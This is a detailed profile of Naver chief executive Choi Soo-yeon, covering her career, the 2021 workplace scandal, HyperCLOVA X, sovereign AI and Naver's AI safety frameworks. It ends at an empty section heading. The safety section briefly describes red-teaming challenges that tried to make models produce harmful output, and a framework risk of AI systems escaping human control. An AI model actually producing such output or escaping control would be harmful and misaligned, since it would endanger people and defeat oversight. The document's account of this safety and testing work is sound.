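# Choi Soo-yeon, chief executive of Naver since 2022, and her public statements on AI

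## Who is Choi Soo-yeon, and how did she come to run Naver?

Choi Soo-yeon (born 1981) is a South Korean lawyer and business executive who has run Naver, the country's largest internet company, since March 2022. Some English-language newspapers spell her name Choi Su-yeon. She had spent most of her career in corporate law when Naver's board chose her in late 2021, a few months after an employee's suicide set off a scandal over workplace bullying. The company also wanted to grow abroad. AI was a small part of her job at that point, and her first speeches as chief executive barely mentioned it.

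### Naver and HyperCLOVA X

Lee Hae-jin founded Naver in 1999 by turning an internal Samsung project into an independent company. South Korea is one of the few countries where a local search engine leads Google without government intervention. In September 2023 Naver had 59% of the market and Google had 31%, according to the Fortune profile *The CEO leading 'Korea's Google' in its battle against Big Tech* (Gordon, 2024). Naver's lead has narrowed since 2016, when its share was 79%, according to *Choi Soo-yeon*, a shorter Fortune profile from 2023.

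Naver also runs the country's second-largest online shopping service, after Coupang, and a payment service called Naver Pay. Its Webtoon platform publishes comic strips to read on a phone, and its cloud business rents computing power and software to other firms. Revenue in 2025 was about 12 trillion won (roughly $9 billion). In the third quarter of 2026 it was 3.47 trillion won, of which 1.95 trillion came from advertising, shopping and related services, 0.49 trillion from payments and finance, and 1.04 trillion from a division that includes webtoons, cloud and other overseas businesses (정, 2026, *네이버, 3분기 매출 3조4724억원⋯AI·콘텐츠 투자에 영업익 4513억원*, on the news site iNews24).

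A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next, which lets it write, translate, summarise and answer questions. HyperCLOVA X is Naver's family of such models, which it launched in August 2023 and trains with an emphasis on Korean. The first products to use it included a chatbot, CLOVA X, and an AI search service, Cue. Naver has claimed that an earlier version, HyperCLOVA, learned from 6,500 times as much Korean data as OpenAI's GPT-3. Naver Cloud, the subsidiary that develops the models, now combines its own Korean data with training techniques from Nemotron, a family of open models from the American chipmaker Nvidia, according to 권 (2026), in *엔비디아 부사장 "네이버와 한국 특화 AI 개발"…네모트론 협력 확대*.

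### Career before 2021

Choi studied at Seoul National University's College of Engineering, in the department of earth and environmental system engineering, as Asia Economy's *81-Year-Born Female 'Convergent Leader' Appointed as Naver Chief* reported at the time of her nomination. She joined Naver, then called NHN, as a graduate recruit in February 2005 and stayed until February 2009. Her work there was in communications and marketing. The dates come from the career profile that Naver published with its announcement of 17 November 2021, and the same profile gives the rest of the sequence:

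| Period | Position or study |
|---|---|
| February 2005 to February 2009 | Naver (then NHN), communications and marketing |
| March 2009 to February 2012 | Yonsei University, graduate school of law |
| March 2012 to October 2019 | Lawyer at Yulchon, a large Seoul law firm |
| July 2017 to June 2018 | Harvard Law School, LL.M. (a one-year master's degree in law) |
| From November 2019 | Naver, head of Global Business Support |

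Choi spent her year at Harvard during her time at Yulchon, where she worked on mergers and acquisitions, capital markets and corporate governance. She also passed the New York bar exam. Although she has an engineering degree, the profile lists no jobs in software development or research.

Accounts of Choi's last job before she became chief executive differ in emphasis. Naver's board said she had been "supporting" the company's various businesses at home and abroad, while KED Global's *Millennial woman takes reins as Naver CEO* (2022) said she had spearheaded its global expansion under Lee, then global investment officer. In its announcement, Naver credited her with no particular deal, but it credited Kim Nam-sun, whom it named as the next finance chief on the same day, with the purchase of Wattpad, a North American web-novel platform, and with a share swap with the retailers E-Mart and Shinsegae.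 Choi probably gave legal and organisational support to a foreign expansion that Lee directed, and worked closely with him. A November 2021 report on the Daum portal, *New Naver CEO is young and a woman*, mentions that she was said to have earned his trust.

### The scandal of 2021 and the appointment

In May 2021 a senior developer at Naver took his own life. Police found a note at his home that described stress at work and named several people. On 1 June Naver suspended four officials, including the chief operating officer, Choi In-hyuk, and the team leader whom colleagues suspected of bullying. Naver had known about the team leader's conduct for years and had not acted, according to Daum's *Tech firms under fire for toxic work environment*. Choi In-hyuk offered to resign as chief operating officer but remained head of the payments subsidiary Naver Financial and of the Happybean Foundation.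 Kim (2021) reported in *Labor union demands Naver Financial chief resign after bullying incident* that the union wanted him out of every position in the group.

A labour ministry survey then suggested that the trouble went well beyond one team. According to Gordon, over half of employees felt they had been bullied at least once in six months. But only 1,982 of the 4,028 employees surveyed answered, according to *South Korean Naver Exposed with Over Half of Employees Bullied at Work*, a summary by the consultancy Seneca ESG, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Even so, more than a tenth of respondents reported bullying at least once a week.

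Han Seong-sook, the chief executive, apologised to the bereaved families and to employees before a National Assembly committee on 6 October 2021, and promised to change whatever needed changing, as Kang, Boo and Moon (2021), in *"Sorry for Workplace Harassment"... Naver's Han Seong-suk Bowing Her Head*, recorded. She left the post one year and four months before her term was due to end. (Han later went into government, and in June 2026 President Lee Jae-myung nominated her as prime minister, according to The News International's *South Korea picks former Naver CEO to lead its AI transformation* (2026).)

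The board nominated Choi on 17 November 2021, citing her ability to solve problems, her understanding of global business strategy and markets, and a "balanced internal and external perspective" on the company that it thought would help long-term change. The last reason fits her career, since she had worked at Naver twice, with a decade outside in between. As chief executive, she was to make sure that the main businesses met their social and legal responsibilities worldwide, expand abroad by getting those businesses to work together, and find new ones through early investment in technology and people. She and Kim Nam-sun would run a "Transition Taskforce" on the new leadership and the structure of the organisation until March. The announcement mentions corporate culture several times, but not the developer's death or AI.

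Gordon later described Choi as a caretaker whom the board had brought in to steady a company in turmoil and show that it was ready to overhaul its culture. Asia Economy pointed to a practical difficulty with her age, since only six of Naver's 120 executives were younger than she was. The same article quoted an unnamed source who expected little to change at the top, because Naver was "fundamentally under Lee Hae-jin's direct control" and making a young lawyer chief executive would improve only the image. One anonymous remark is weak evidence, but how much Choi decides, and how much Lee does, matters for interpreting her public statements since then.

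Before taking office, Choi met about 400 employees to hear what they thought was wrong. On 14 March 2022 shareholders elected her a director, and the board made her chief executive directly afterwards. The term was three years, according to Kang and Lee's *Launched 'Choi Su-yeon'... Sailing as a 'Global Naver'*. The UN Global Compact, the United Nations' corporate sustainability initiative, noted when she joined its board that she was Naver's second female chief executive and the youngest who was not a founder.

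She told the shareholders that restoring a corporate culture of "trust and autonomy" would be "the first task for NAVER to accomplish", according to the English text Naver (2022) published. Speaking to reporters after the meeting, she promised measures against bullying within the week. Her best-known change was to bring back remote work, which few South Korean companies offered after the pandemic. In September 2022 another employee died by suicide while on maternity leave, and her family later said that she was mistreated at work. A company spokesperson told Gordon that Naver's own investigation had found no evidence of harassment and that the labour ministry could not confirm the family's claims.

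### AI in her first statements

Choi mentioned AI once in the March speech, when she listed the businesses that made Naver "a very unique internet company": search, e-commerce, content, fintech, cloud, AI and robotics. She then talked about growing faster abroad, combining existing businesses and raising the share price. The last point was somewhat urgent because Naver's shares closed that day at 329,000 won, 29% below their peak the previous July.

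She said a little more about AI a month later in Naver's *The First Message from CEO Choi Soo-yeon* (2022), an interview-style text in which she goes through the company's markets one by one. In Japan, Naver planned to help small businesses sell online and to sell companies services such as Clova, its AI platform for tasks such as speech and image recognition. Its plans for the United States centred on webtoons and web novels. She made her only claim about AI itself when discussing Europe, where she said Naver was "the only Korean company with globally recognized AI technology" and credited the researchers at Naver Labs Europe, its laboratory in Grenoble. She then went straight on to second-hand shopping and the Spanish resale site Wallapop.

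Neither text mentions language models, the risks of AI or what governments should do about it. She set commercial goals of a billion users worldwide, up from 700 million, and 15 trillion won in revenue within five years. (Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to just under 14 trillion won a year, with some months of the five years left.) She described her role as a "focal point" among Naver's businesses, at the centre of the organisation rather than above it. All this is unsurprising for the spring of 2022, because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November, and the AI projects for which journalists now seek Choi out were largely a response to it. But it means she came to AI as a manager whose company suddenly needed a position on it, and these speeches contain no earlier record of her own views on the subject.

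### Who speaks for Naver on AI

Three sets of people speak for Naver on AI, and press reports easily confuse them. Choi speaks as chief executive, Lee Hae-jin as founder, and the heads of Naver Cloud for the subsidiary that builds the models. Lee's statements include a speech on AI in May 2024, when he was still global investment officer.

The division of roles between Choi and Lee became more formal on 26 March 2025, when shareholders re-elected Choi to the board and elected Lee alongside her. The directors then made Lee chairman and gave Choi a second term as chief executive. Naver said in its announcement that it needed Lee to set its medium- and long-term direction as AI changed the industry. Choi's second term would focus on "On-Service AI", Naver's name for building AI into its existing services, such as search, shopping and content. The announcement doesn't give the length of the term,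 but another three years would take her to March 2028.

Lee's and Choi's remarks that day fit the division. Lee told reporters after the meeting that Naver would build sovereign AI (AI that a country can develop and run with its own resources), according to KED Global's *Naver to build sovereign AI, says founder Lee after return* (2025). Choi talked about products. Asia Economy's *CEO Choi Su-yeon at the General Meeting* reports that she told shareholders AI should be part of the core services, where users would notice the difference, rather than a separate service. She also said that Naver would launch AI Briefing, a feature built on HyperCLOVA X, the next day. Choi uses the term sovereign AI as well.

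The board still described the two jobs this way in 2026, when it justified their bonuses. It credited Choi with carrying out on-service AI early and turning it into business results, and Lee with setting long-term direction and improving governance (company half-year filing, reported in 정, 2026, *최수연 네이버 대표, 상반기 보수 26억원⋯이해진 의장 16억원*). Choi's bonus was 1.43 billion won and Lee's was 760 million.

Kim Yu-won is the chief executive of Naver Cloud, and Sung Nak-ho heads its technical work on large-scale AI. Both spoke in September 2026 at a seminar for South Korea's defence ministry and armed forces. Sung showed a simulation in which AI steered a drone, and said that tests with real aircraft were under way (최, 2026, *왜 네이버가 국방에?*). Kim and Lee have taken the public lead on Naver's alliance with Nvidia. On 2 June 2026 Kim presented a joint plan for "AI factories" (large data centres for AI) at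 an Nvidia partner meeting in Taiwan (최, 2026, *네이버클라우드, 엔비디아와 '글로벌 AI 팩토리 도약' 선언… 인프라·모델·서비스 전방위 동맹*). Six days later Lee announced a global partnership on such data centres with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A statement that a newspaper attributes only to "Naver" may therefore come from any of them, and is less likely to be Choi's own if it concerns military uses or the Nvidia alliance.

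Choi was still chief executive on 12 November 2026, when she led the call on Naver's third-quarter results. She announced a contract worth about 2 trillion won to supply computing power to an American company that runs AI models for customers. She also said that before the end of the year Naver would release an AI agent app that carries out tasks such as bookings and purchases for users (정, 2026, *네이버 "2조원 규모 AI 인프라 계약⋯물류 자회사 설립, 배송 경쟁력 강화"*).

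## What has Choi said about HyperCLOVA X and competing with the global technology companies?

Google had about 40 times Naver's revenue in 2024, so Choi has had to explain why Naver should build large language models. She usually answers that a model made in Korea will understand the language and the country better than an American one, and that other countries will want their own models for the same reason. She also argues that Naver can put its models straight into services Koreans already use, a point she has talked about more since 2025.

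### "Survived competition against Google and Amazon"

Choi gave her first interview to the international press in spring 2024, about eight months after Naver launched HyperCLOVA X. She told Gordon that Naver might be "the only company in the world" to have "survived competition against Google and Amazon". She said the world was moving toward having only one or two search companies and one or two shopping companies, and that Naver "constantly fights against such a world". She thought Naver might gain an edge in AI for Korean and other languages while American companies dominated English.

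Search figures mostly support the claim about Google. Naver lost share for years before the interview but has since won some back, as 변 (2026) reported in June in *AI 검색 확산에도 포털은 네이버 독주*.

| Period | Naver | Google | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 79% | not given | Fortune |
| 2022 | 62.2% | not given | Fortune |
| September 2023 | 59% | 31% | Gordon |
| 1 January to 13 June 2026 | 64.48% | 28.27% | 변 |

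The 2026 shares come from InternetTrend, a web analytics service, and Fortune doesn't say who measured the earlier ones, so the rows may not be strictly comparable. But 변 expected 2026 to be Naver's best year since 2018, when its share was 71.17%, which also points to a recovery.

The ranking counts only search engines, so it excludes questions that people ask ChatGPT instead. ChatGPT has grown quickly in South Korea. In January 2026, the number of people using both the ChatGPT and Naver apps was 4.7 times what it had been a year earlier. Naver has held off Google in search, but these shares don't measure how it is doing against OpenAI.

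The claim about Amazon is weaker. Amazon's platform was fourth in South Korean online shopping in 2024, so it was hardly Naver's main rival there. The phrase "the only company in the world" also depends on counting search and shopping together, because local search engines lead in a few other countries too.

### How good is HyperCLOVA X in Korean?

On 5 June 2024 Choi spoke at Innovate Korea, a forum in the city of Daejeon. She said that AI needs people, money and earlier research, and that South Korea has little of any of them. Naver had therefore spent more than 20% of its sales on research and development, and had put much effort into "making a perfect Korean-language AI model". Her aims were AI in services that 35 million people could use every day, and "a new alternative" for other countries that want an AI industry. (She mentioned the Naver AI Safety Framework as part of this offer.)

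Jie (2024), in *Naver CEO affirms commitment to develop safe, sovereign AI*, added that HyperCLOVA X had better Korean than ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The newspaper made this claim in its own words, without quoting Choi or citing a test. Google had renamed Bard as Gemini four months earlier, so the comparison was probably old. Gordon wrote that "recent studies" put HyperCLOVA X ahead of OpenAI's GPT in Korean, but did not name the studies or the version of GPT. The claim may have been true on some test in early 2024, but it is weak evidence of how the models of 2026 compare.

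In a newer test in July 2026, Naver gave the model behind its AI search service a score of 108 for "service capability", against an average of 100 for comparable global models, according to 주 (2026), in *AI탭 꺼낸 네이버, '실행형 AI 검색' 본격화..."다음은 멀티모달*. The score covers tasks such as searching, buying and booking. Naver designed the test and compared a small model with others in its class, so the result is no evidence that HyperCLOVA X writes or understands Korean better than the largest American models.

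The South Korean government ran a more independent comparison of five domestic teams in January 2026. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7, and led in all three parts: benchmarks, expert review and user trials. Naver Cloud passed on performance, according to Venture Square, but the ministry did not publish Naver Cloud's score. A ministry official said Korean models still trailed the best in the world. On this evidence, Naver was one of several capable Korean developers, but not the strongest.

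### The argument for sovereign AI

Choi made her fullest case for sovereign AI on 19 July 2024, on a panel at the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry's Jeju Forum. According to Naver's summary of her answers, *CEO Choi Soo-yeon takes part in panel discussion*, she called sovereign AI the result of "intense contemplation" about how Naver should compete with the global technology companies. She also recalled talking with Nvidia's Jensen Huang about models with a good knowledge of a place's language and culture, as opposed to a "foreigner-like" model that is merely fluent in many languages.

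Her argument runs as follows:

1. A search engine shows documents with various points of view, and users choose among them.
2. An AI service will mostly show users one answer, which the AI has selected.
3. That answer depends on the data from which the model learned.
4. Questions do not have one single right answer.
5. The world therefore needs a variety of models that understand the history and culture of different regions.

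Choi gave no example, but the dispute over the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo is one. Goguryeo covered much of what is now North Korea and north-eastern China. Koreans regard it as one of the Three Kingdoms of Korea, while a Chinese state research project in the 2000s treated it as part of China's history. Someone who searches for Goguryeo can open pages from both countries. A chatbot may give only one account, and a model trained mostly on Chinese text would probably favour China's. If the whole world used that model, fewer people would see the Korean account, which a Korean model could provide.

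However, it adds variety between countries much more than within them. A user in Seoul who asks only a Korean model still gets one answer, probably the one most people in Seoul already believe. She might learn more about the dispute from a foreign model. This is a serious problem for an argument that starts from the user's freedom to choose among sources, and Choi did not address it in her published answers.

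The second step is also less fixed than she made it sound. A chatbot can describe both accounts of Goguryeo and link to the sources, so a developer can restore some of the variety inside a single model. She overstated the fourth step in Jeju when she said "there is no one single answer to anything in the world", since arithmetic questions have single answers. Three months earlier she had told Gordon only that "not all questions" have one, which is true and is enough for her argument.

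Even if the argument is right, it doesn't settle who should build the models. Choi wants Naver to supply its technology to other countries, and by 2024 Naver was working with the oil company Saudi Aramco on an Arabic model. Such a model could use local language and data and still depend on a Korean company. Whether it gives Saudi Arabia any sovereignty depends on who controls the finished model and the computers that run it.

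Choi has since used the term even more broadly. In February 2026 she told investors that revenue from Saudi Arabia had set a "monetization reference for sovereign AI", according to Naver's *Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The revenue came from digital twins (detailed virtual copies of cities) and a "super app" Naver was developing with a Saudi ministry. Neither is a language model, so "sovereign AI" in her speeches to investors can mean almost any technology that Naver sells to a foreign government.

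Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, shares Choi's concern about diversity. The Korea Times (2025) reported that he told reporters in March 2025 it would be "incredibly unfortunate" for the world to rely on one or two search engines or AI platforms. Choi had told Gordon much the same thing a year before, and the view is probably best read as the company's position.

### The national foundation model project

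Choi also said in Jeju that South Korea was practically the only Asian country apart from China to have built a very large model centred on its own language "from scratch" and used it across its services, according to Asia Business Daily's *Collaborating with Various Companies to Expand the 'Global Sovereign AI' Ecosystem*. The claim caused Naver some trouble eighteen months later, when the government ruled that Naver Cloud's latest model was not independent enough for a national project.

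The Ministry of Science and ICT runs the project to produce Korean foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can adapt. It lends the teams computing power and drops some at each stage. On 15 January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). NC AI's scores were too low, while Naver Cloud failed only the originality test.

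Its entry, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, was the only one of the five that could handle images, video and sound as well as text. It used the vision encoder from Qwen, an open model by the Chinese company Alibaba, to turn images into numbers that a language model can work with. The encoder reportedly made up about 12% of the parameters in Naver's model, the values it learned in training, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project*.

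The ministry allowed teams to start from an outside encoder's open design, but they had to reset the weights (the learned values) and train the encoder themselves. It objected that Naver had left the weights "frozen", exactly as the original developer had trained them. According to a ministry official, in a briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Naver stated in its own technical report that it had used existing weights for both its video and audio encoders.

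Naver Cloud replied that it had chosen a proven encoder for efficiency and compatibility with other systems. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve, which only carries signals to the brain. It also said that it had its own encoders and could switch to them, but the ministry had already closed the evaluation and did not consider this. Naver Cloud accepted the decision. The ministry opened a new place in the second round to any company, including those it had just eliminated, but Naver Cloud told Digital Today that it was not considering another attempt.

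Choi said on the 6 February earnings call, "We fully respect and humbly accept the government's judgment," but "we do not believe the result reflects our technological competitiveness" (The Investor).

She had a point, since Naver Cloud met the performance standard and had trained most of the model itself. The original rule could probably have been clearer too, since the ministry promised more specific standards for the next round, including scores for how much of the training a team had done. But the other teams met the rule, and Naver had not asked the ministry about encoders beforehand. The optic nerve comparison also understates the encoder's role, because an encoder helps determine which features of an image the model detects. A borrowed encoder would be a technical detail for most companies, but it was embarrassing for Naver because Choi had been promoting independence. It does not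 disprove her statement in Jeju, which was about an earlier generation of models.

Naver Cloud has continued to work on its weakness in vision technology and to cooperate with the government. In June 2026 it showed HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, a small model for equipment such as drones and military vehicles, and highlighted the vision technology it had developed for the model (강, 2026, *네이버클라우드, 경량 옴니모달 모델 공개*). In September the same ministry chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud to build a foundation model for cybersecurity, and planned to provide up to 256 Nvidia B200 chips (The Korea Times, 2026). The main project continues without Naver, and the ministry expects to pick two finalists in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

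### Reliance on Nvidia

In the April 2024 interview, Choi also talked about chips. "It's not healthy to rely on just one company," she said, and when Gordon asked whether she meant Nvidia, she smiled and said yes. Naver was then working with Samsung and Intel on alternatives. In March 2026 she discussed cooperation with Lisa Su, chief executive of Nvidia's rival AMD.

But Naver has moved much closer to Nvidia since the interview. In June 2026 the companies agreed to research several stages of training together and to use Nvidia's Nemotron to improve HyperCLOVA X. In July they and the investment firm Brookfield announced that the first Nvidia-based "AI factory" at Naver's data centre in Sejong would grow from 55 to 200 megawatts (Naver, Brookfield and NVIDIA's *NAVER Partners with Brookfield and NVIDIA to Expand Korea's National AI Factory* (2026)). Nvidia also bought new shares in Naver.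 On the August earnings call Choi said the investment meant that the two companies now shared business risk and were no longer just technical collaborators.

*네이버, 엔비디아 기술로 AI 고도화* (김, 2026) cites an unnamed person in the Korean AI industry who said that Naver was ultimately Nvidia's customer and that its ability to build its own models could weaken. The same person asked who would own the weights of a model that Naver trained with Nvidia's help. Lee Ki-chang, a director at Naver Cloud, has described the relationship as two-way, with Naver contributing its experience of running services and using what the other members of Nvidia's Nemotron group share.

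Dependence on foreign chips is a weak objection to Naver in particular, since the government's own projects also run on Nvidia hardware, but dependence on foreign models matters more. In 2024 Choi worried about relying on one chip supplier, and by the end of 2026 that supplier also provided some of the model technology and part of the capital. Naver now has a weaker claim to a model developed without help from foreign companies, but it can still promise Korean customers that their data will stay in a Korean data centre under Korean management, which may be all the sovereignty most of them want.

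### On-service AI

The theme of Choi's second term is "on-service AI", which means that Naver competes less on the quality of its model than on what the model can do inside Naver's search, shopping, maps and payments. OpenAI and Google may have stronger models, but Naver can use its own in South Korea's second-largest shopping service, which it runs.

The first large product was AI Briefing, which puts a written summary above the search results. By the February 2026 call it appeared on 20% of searches, and Choi planned to roughly double that by the end of the year. She said that searches of 15 characters or more had more than doubled since soon after the launch, and that clicks on suggested follow-up questions had risen more than sixfold. Smaller models and better use of chips had cut the cost of producing answers by over 30%. These are Naver's own figures, and the growth in clicks is measured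 from the feature's first months. Leading users towards a summary is also somewhat at odds with the Jeju argument, which treated a single AI answer as the danger, although Naver still shows the list of results underneath.

AI Tab, a conversational search service that Naver opened to paying members in late April 2026 and to everyone in June, takes the idea further. Users can ask a question in ordinary language, narrow it down with further questions, and then buy the product or book the table in another Naver service. AI Tab runs on a small version of HyperCLOVA X that learned from shopping and local business data from the first stage of its training. Naver has built software around the model that blocks unsuitable answers and connects requests to the right service. Choi said in August that AI Tab had passed 10 million monthly users (박, 2026, *최수연, '네이버-엔비디아' 혈맹 강조*). Advertising in AI Briefing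 had started a few days earlier, and she expected it to add to Naver's existing search advertising rather than replace it.

Choi's 2026 speeches have also shifted in focus from AI models to their uses. In April she spoke about "AI as social infrastructure" at SusHi Tech Tokyo, a technology conference. On 31 October she appeared with Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, at a German business conference in Seoul, where she said that industrial AI would reach its real tipping point when small companies could use it easily (박 (2026), in *네이버 최수연 "中企까지 AI 활용할 때 산업 티핑포인트 올 것"*). According to Jo (2026), in *Siemens, Naver CEOs push industrial AI beyond pilot projects*, she told companies to organise their scattered records first and warned that producing more reports with AI does not make a business more productive. She said they should check instead whether it shortens waiting times or removes repetitive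 work. She also said that people's role in checking results grows as AI does more.

The personal agent app that Choi announced on 12 November 2026 applies this last point to consumers. 박 (2026), in *네이버, '실행'하는 AI 에이전트로 승부수…AI 팩토리 수익화 속도*, quotes her as saying that users decide on payments and final bookings themselves, and that the app asks for confirmation before it sends an email or adds an event to a calendar. Naver keeps each user's data in a separate, encrypted space. The app combines Naver's models with outside ones according to the task, but a Naver model conducts the conversation. Choi has thus settled for controlling the part that users see and is willing to buy in technology for the rest.

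On the same call, Kim Hee-cheol, the finance chief, said that Naver was discussing AI computing contracts with more than ten companies. Operating profit fell 20.9% from a year earlier to 451.3 billion won, which Kim blamed on spending on infrastructure, sports rights and marketing, according to 정. The reporter, not Choi, compared Naver's app with an agent from Meta.

Choi expects people to choose an agent mainly on trust and security, and believes Naver's long record in search and payments will set it apart. She said the app could later expand to Japan, the United States and Europe. The advantages she listed, such as Koreans' trust in a Naver account, are mostly domestic, so Naver would have to compete in those markets without many of them.

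## What has Choi said about AI safety, and what part did she play at the AI summits?

When Choi talks about AI safety, she usually means preventing harmful or biased answers and respecting local cultures. Naver's 2024 safety framework also covers the possibility that people could lose control of AI. Naver made an international commitment on severe risks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, but Lee Hae-jin spoke for the company there. Choi spoke at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, mostly about Naver's products.

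### The AI Seoul Summit

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Choi's known part came just before it opened, when Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, visited Naver's headquarters. Donelan asked how Naver approached AI safety, according to the questions and answers that Naver published on 20 May. Choi replied that the company had thought early on about how AI would influence society, and cited the AI Ethics Principles it adopted in 2021 and the "Red Team" it ran to make generative AI safer. Her only other published answer was about the competitiveness of Korean industry.

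A red team tries to make a model produce harmful output so that its developers can fix the faults. In April 2024 Naver also held a public Red Teaming Challenge, in which participants tried to get language models to produce disinformation, discriminatory remarks, illegal content and other harmful answers.

Lee took part in the leaders' session, held by video on 21 May. He made much the same case for diverse AI models that Choi made in Jeju two months later, but he tied it to safety, arguing that children and teenagers are especially open to the influence of an AI that gives only one answer. He said that if a few AI systems dominated, their answers would limit how people saw history and culture, and he quoted George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, "Who controls the past controls the future". He also promised that Naver would publish a safety framework the next month (Naver's account of the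 speech).

It is less clear who represented Naver on 22 May. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom among the main companies at the ministers' sessions, but not Naver. The list ends in "etc.", so Naver may still have been there. The British government's participants list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes Naver, but without individuals' names.

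At the AI Global Forum, a separate event the same day, Ha Jung-woo of Naver Cloud spoke in an expert session on digital rights. He said Naver had a dedicated privacy team and always got users' consent before using their data to improve models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global AI Experts Unite*. Company representatives also joined the science minister at the forum to announce a business pledge, but the same newspaper's report on the pledge doesn't name Naver's representative. Choi may have attended, but there is no evidence that she spoke on either day.

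### What Naver promised in Seoul

Naver joined two voluntary agreements at the summit. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made on 21 May, concern severe risks from the most capable models. Each company promised to publish a framework for measuring those risks that set out when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" and how the company would keep risks below that threshold. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" (Kim (2024), in *Global tech giants pledge safety commitments at AI summit in Seoul*).

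The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), dated 22 May, is broader and less demanding than the Frontier Commitments. Its 14 original signatories promised to research safety, manage risks, work on watermarks for AI-generated content, help small companies, train specialists and offer services to vulnerable groups. It refers to the Frontier Commitments with approval but contains no risk thresholds and no promise to stop developing a model. Several of its promises apply only "where appropriate".

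Naver acted on the point about watermarks in July 2024, when it became the first South Korean member of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops standards for identifying AI-generated content. The Frontier Commitments are harder to keep, because they require a company to say in advance what would make it stop developing or deploying a model.

### The Naver AI Safety Framework of 2024

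Naver published its *AI Safety Framework* on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the summit. The framework covers two kinds of risk. "Loss of control" means that AI systems cause the "severe disempowerment of the human species". "Misuse" means that people use AI against its original purpose, for example to develop biochemical weapons.

Naver planned to assess "frontier AI", the most capable systems that exist now or will in the next few years, for the risk of loss of control every three months. It would assess a system sooner if its performance had increased sixfold, which Naver could estimate from the computing power used in training. It set no cycle for less advanced "hyperscale" systems, and would decide on "future AI" once its capabilities were clearer.

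For misuse, the decision on release depends on what the system is for and how much it needs safety guardrails:

| Purpose | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General | Release and monitor | Withhold until Naver has taken further safety measures |
| Special | Release to authorised users only | Do not release |

Suppose Naver trained a new HyperCLOVA X with seven times the computing power of the last version, and testers found that it could help a chemist design poisons. The increase in computing power would be a reason to evaluate the model early for loss of control. As a general chatbot, it would have a high need for guardrails, so Naver would hold it back until it reliably refused dangerous requests. Naver could then release the model and keep monitoring it.

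A version for drug researchers would be harder, because they might need the same knowledge of toxic compounds. If Naver judged the need for guardrails to be low, it could give approved laboratories access. If it judged the need to be high, it could not release the system at all. Everything therefore depends on the line between "low" and "high", and Naver gives no test for drawing it. (Its launch announcement was also more lenient than the framework. It said Naver would withhold any system with a high need for safety measures only until it had reduced the risks, whatever the system's purpose.)

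Three bodies shared responsibility for these decisions. The Future AI Center brought teams together to discuss risks, a risk management working group chose which issues to take to the board, and the board or its risk management committee made the final decision. Choi had some influence over both the discussions and the final decision. She was a director, and the center, which Ha led with about 100 staff, had reported directly to her since January 2024 (The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*). But the framework gives the chief executive no separate power to approve or stop a release.

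Naver published a framework as promised, but it only partly meets the Frontier Commitments. For loss of control, the framework sets out when Naver will evaluate its systems but not which findings would be intolerable. The strictest response it provides for is not releasing a system, and it has no rule for when to stop developing one. It is also unclear whether HyperCLOVA X counted as frontier AI. If Naver classed it only as hyperscale, the quarterly evaluations would not have applied to the company's main model.

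### The CHEC process and the 2026 revision

Naver also has an older process for reviewing its products, the Consultation on Human-Centered AI's Ethical Considerations (CHEC), which it introduced in 2022 to apply its ethics principles to new services. Park Woo-chul, a Naver lawyer, said at a United Nations event in Geneva in December 2024 that ethics principles could become "mere platitudes" if the people applying them did not understand how teams worked. CHEC therefore starts while a team is still planning a service, and is meant as a conversation rather than a one-sided inspection, according to Naver's *NAVER Shares AI Safety Policy Case at UN* (2024). This probably makes developers more willing to raise problems early, but Naver doesn't say in its description whether the reviewers can block a launch over a team's objections.

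In July 2026 Naver replaced the framework with a new version, and it now calls the 2024 text a "Beta". Song Dae-seop, Naver's AI safety policy leader, presented the revision at a forum in Seoul. He said the problem used to be how to make one model safe, and now also includes how to run services that combine several models and have tens of millions of users (Lee So-hyun (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*).

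Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) differs from the original in most of the points that matter for severe risks:

| | June 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main object of assessment | AI systems, especially large models | Services, which may combine several models |
| Risks | Loss of control and misuse | Harm to life and safety, economic harm, unjust discrimination |
| Timing of evaluations | Every three months for frontier AI, or after a sixfold increase in performance | Before and after a service's launch |
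| Strictest outcome in the risk matrix | Do not release | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating afterwards |
| Final decision | Board or its risk management committee | Board or its risk management committee |

Naver now considers each of the three harms for users, for other members of society and for the "AI service ecosystem", which gives nine categories. The poison example would still fit under harm to the life and safety of members of society. Loss of control no longer has its own category, and Naver doesn't say in the new text whether the quarterly evaluations continue. It does say it will use safety evaluations to decide whether a service meets its standards, so it could presumably still refuse to launch one.

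The change makes sense for most of what Naver sells. A shopping agent is much more likely to cost someone money than to threaten humanity, and a test of the underlying model may miss faults that appear only when the model is connected to payments. But Naver had reason to keep the old checks too, because it still develops its own models and its commitment in Seoul was about severe risks. Version 2.0 is more useful than the previous version for judging the safety of Naver's products, but less useful for judging how the company would handle a dangerous model.

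In March 2026 Naver set up an AI Safety Center under its chief responsibility officer. The centre guides service teams through CHEC 2.0, an expanded review that covers safety as well as ethics. Naver says it used CHEC 2.0 to check AI Tab from design to launch.

### Evaluations and outside assessments

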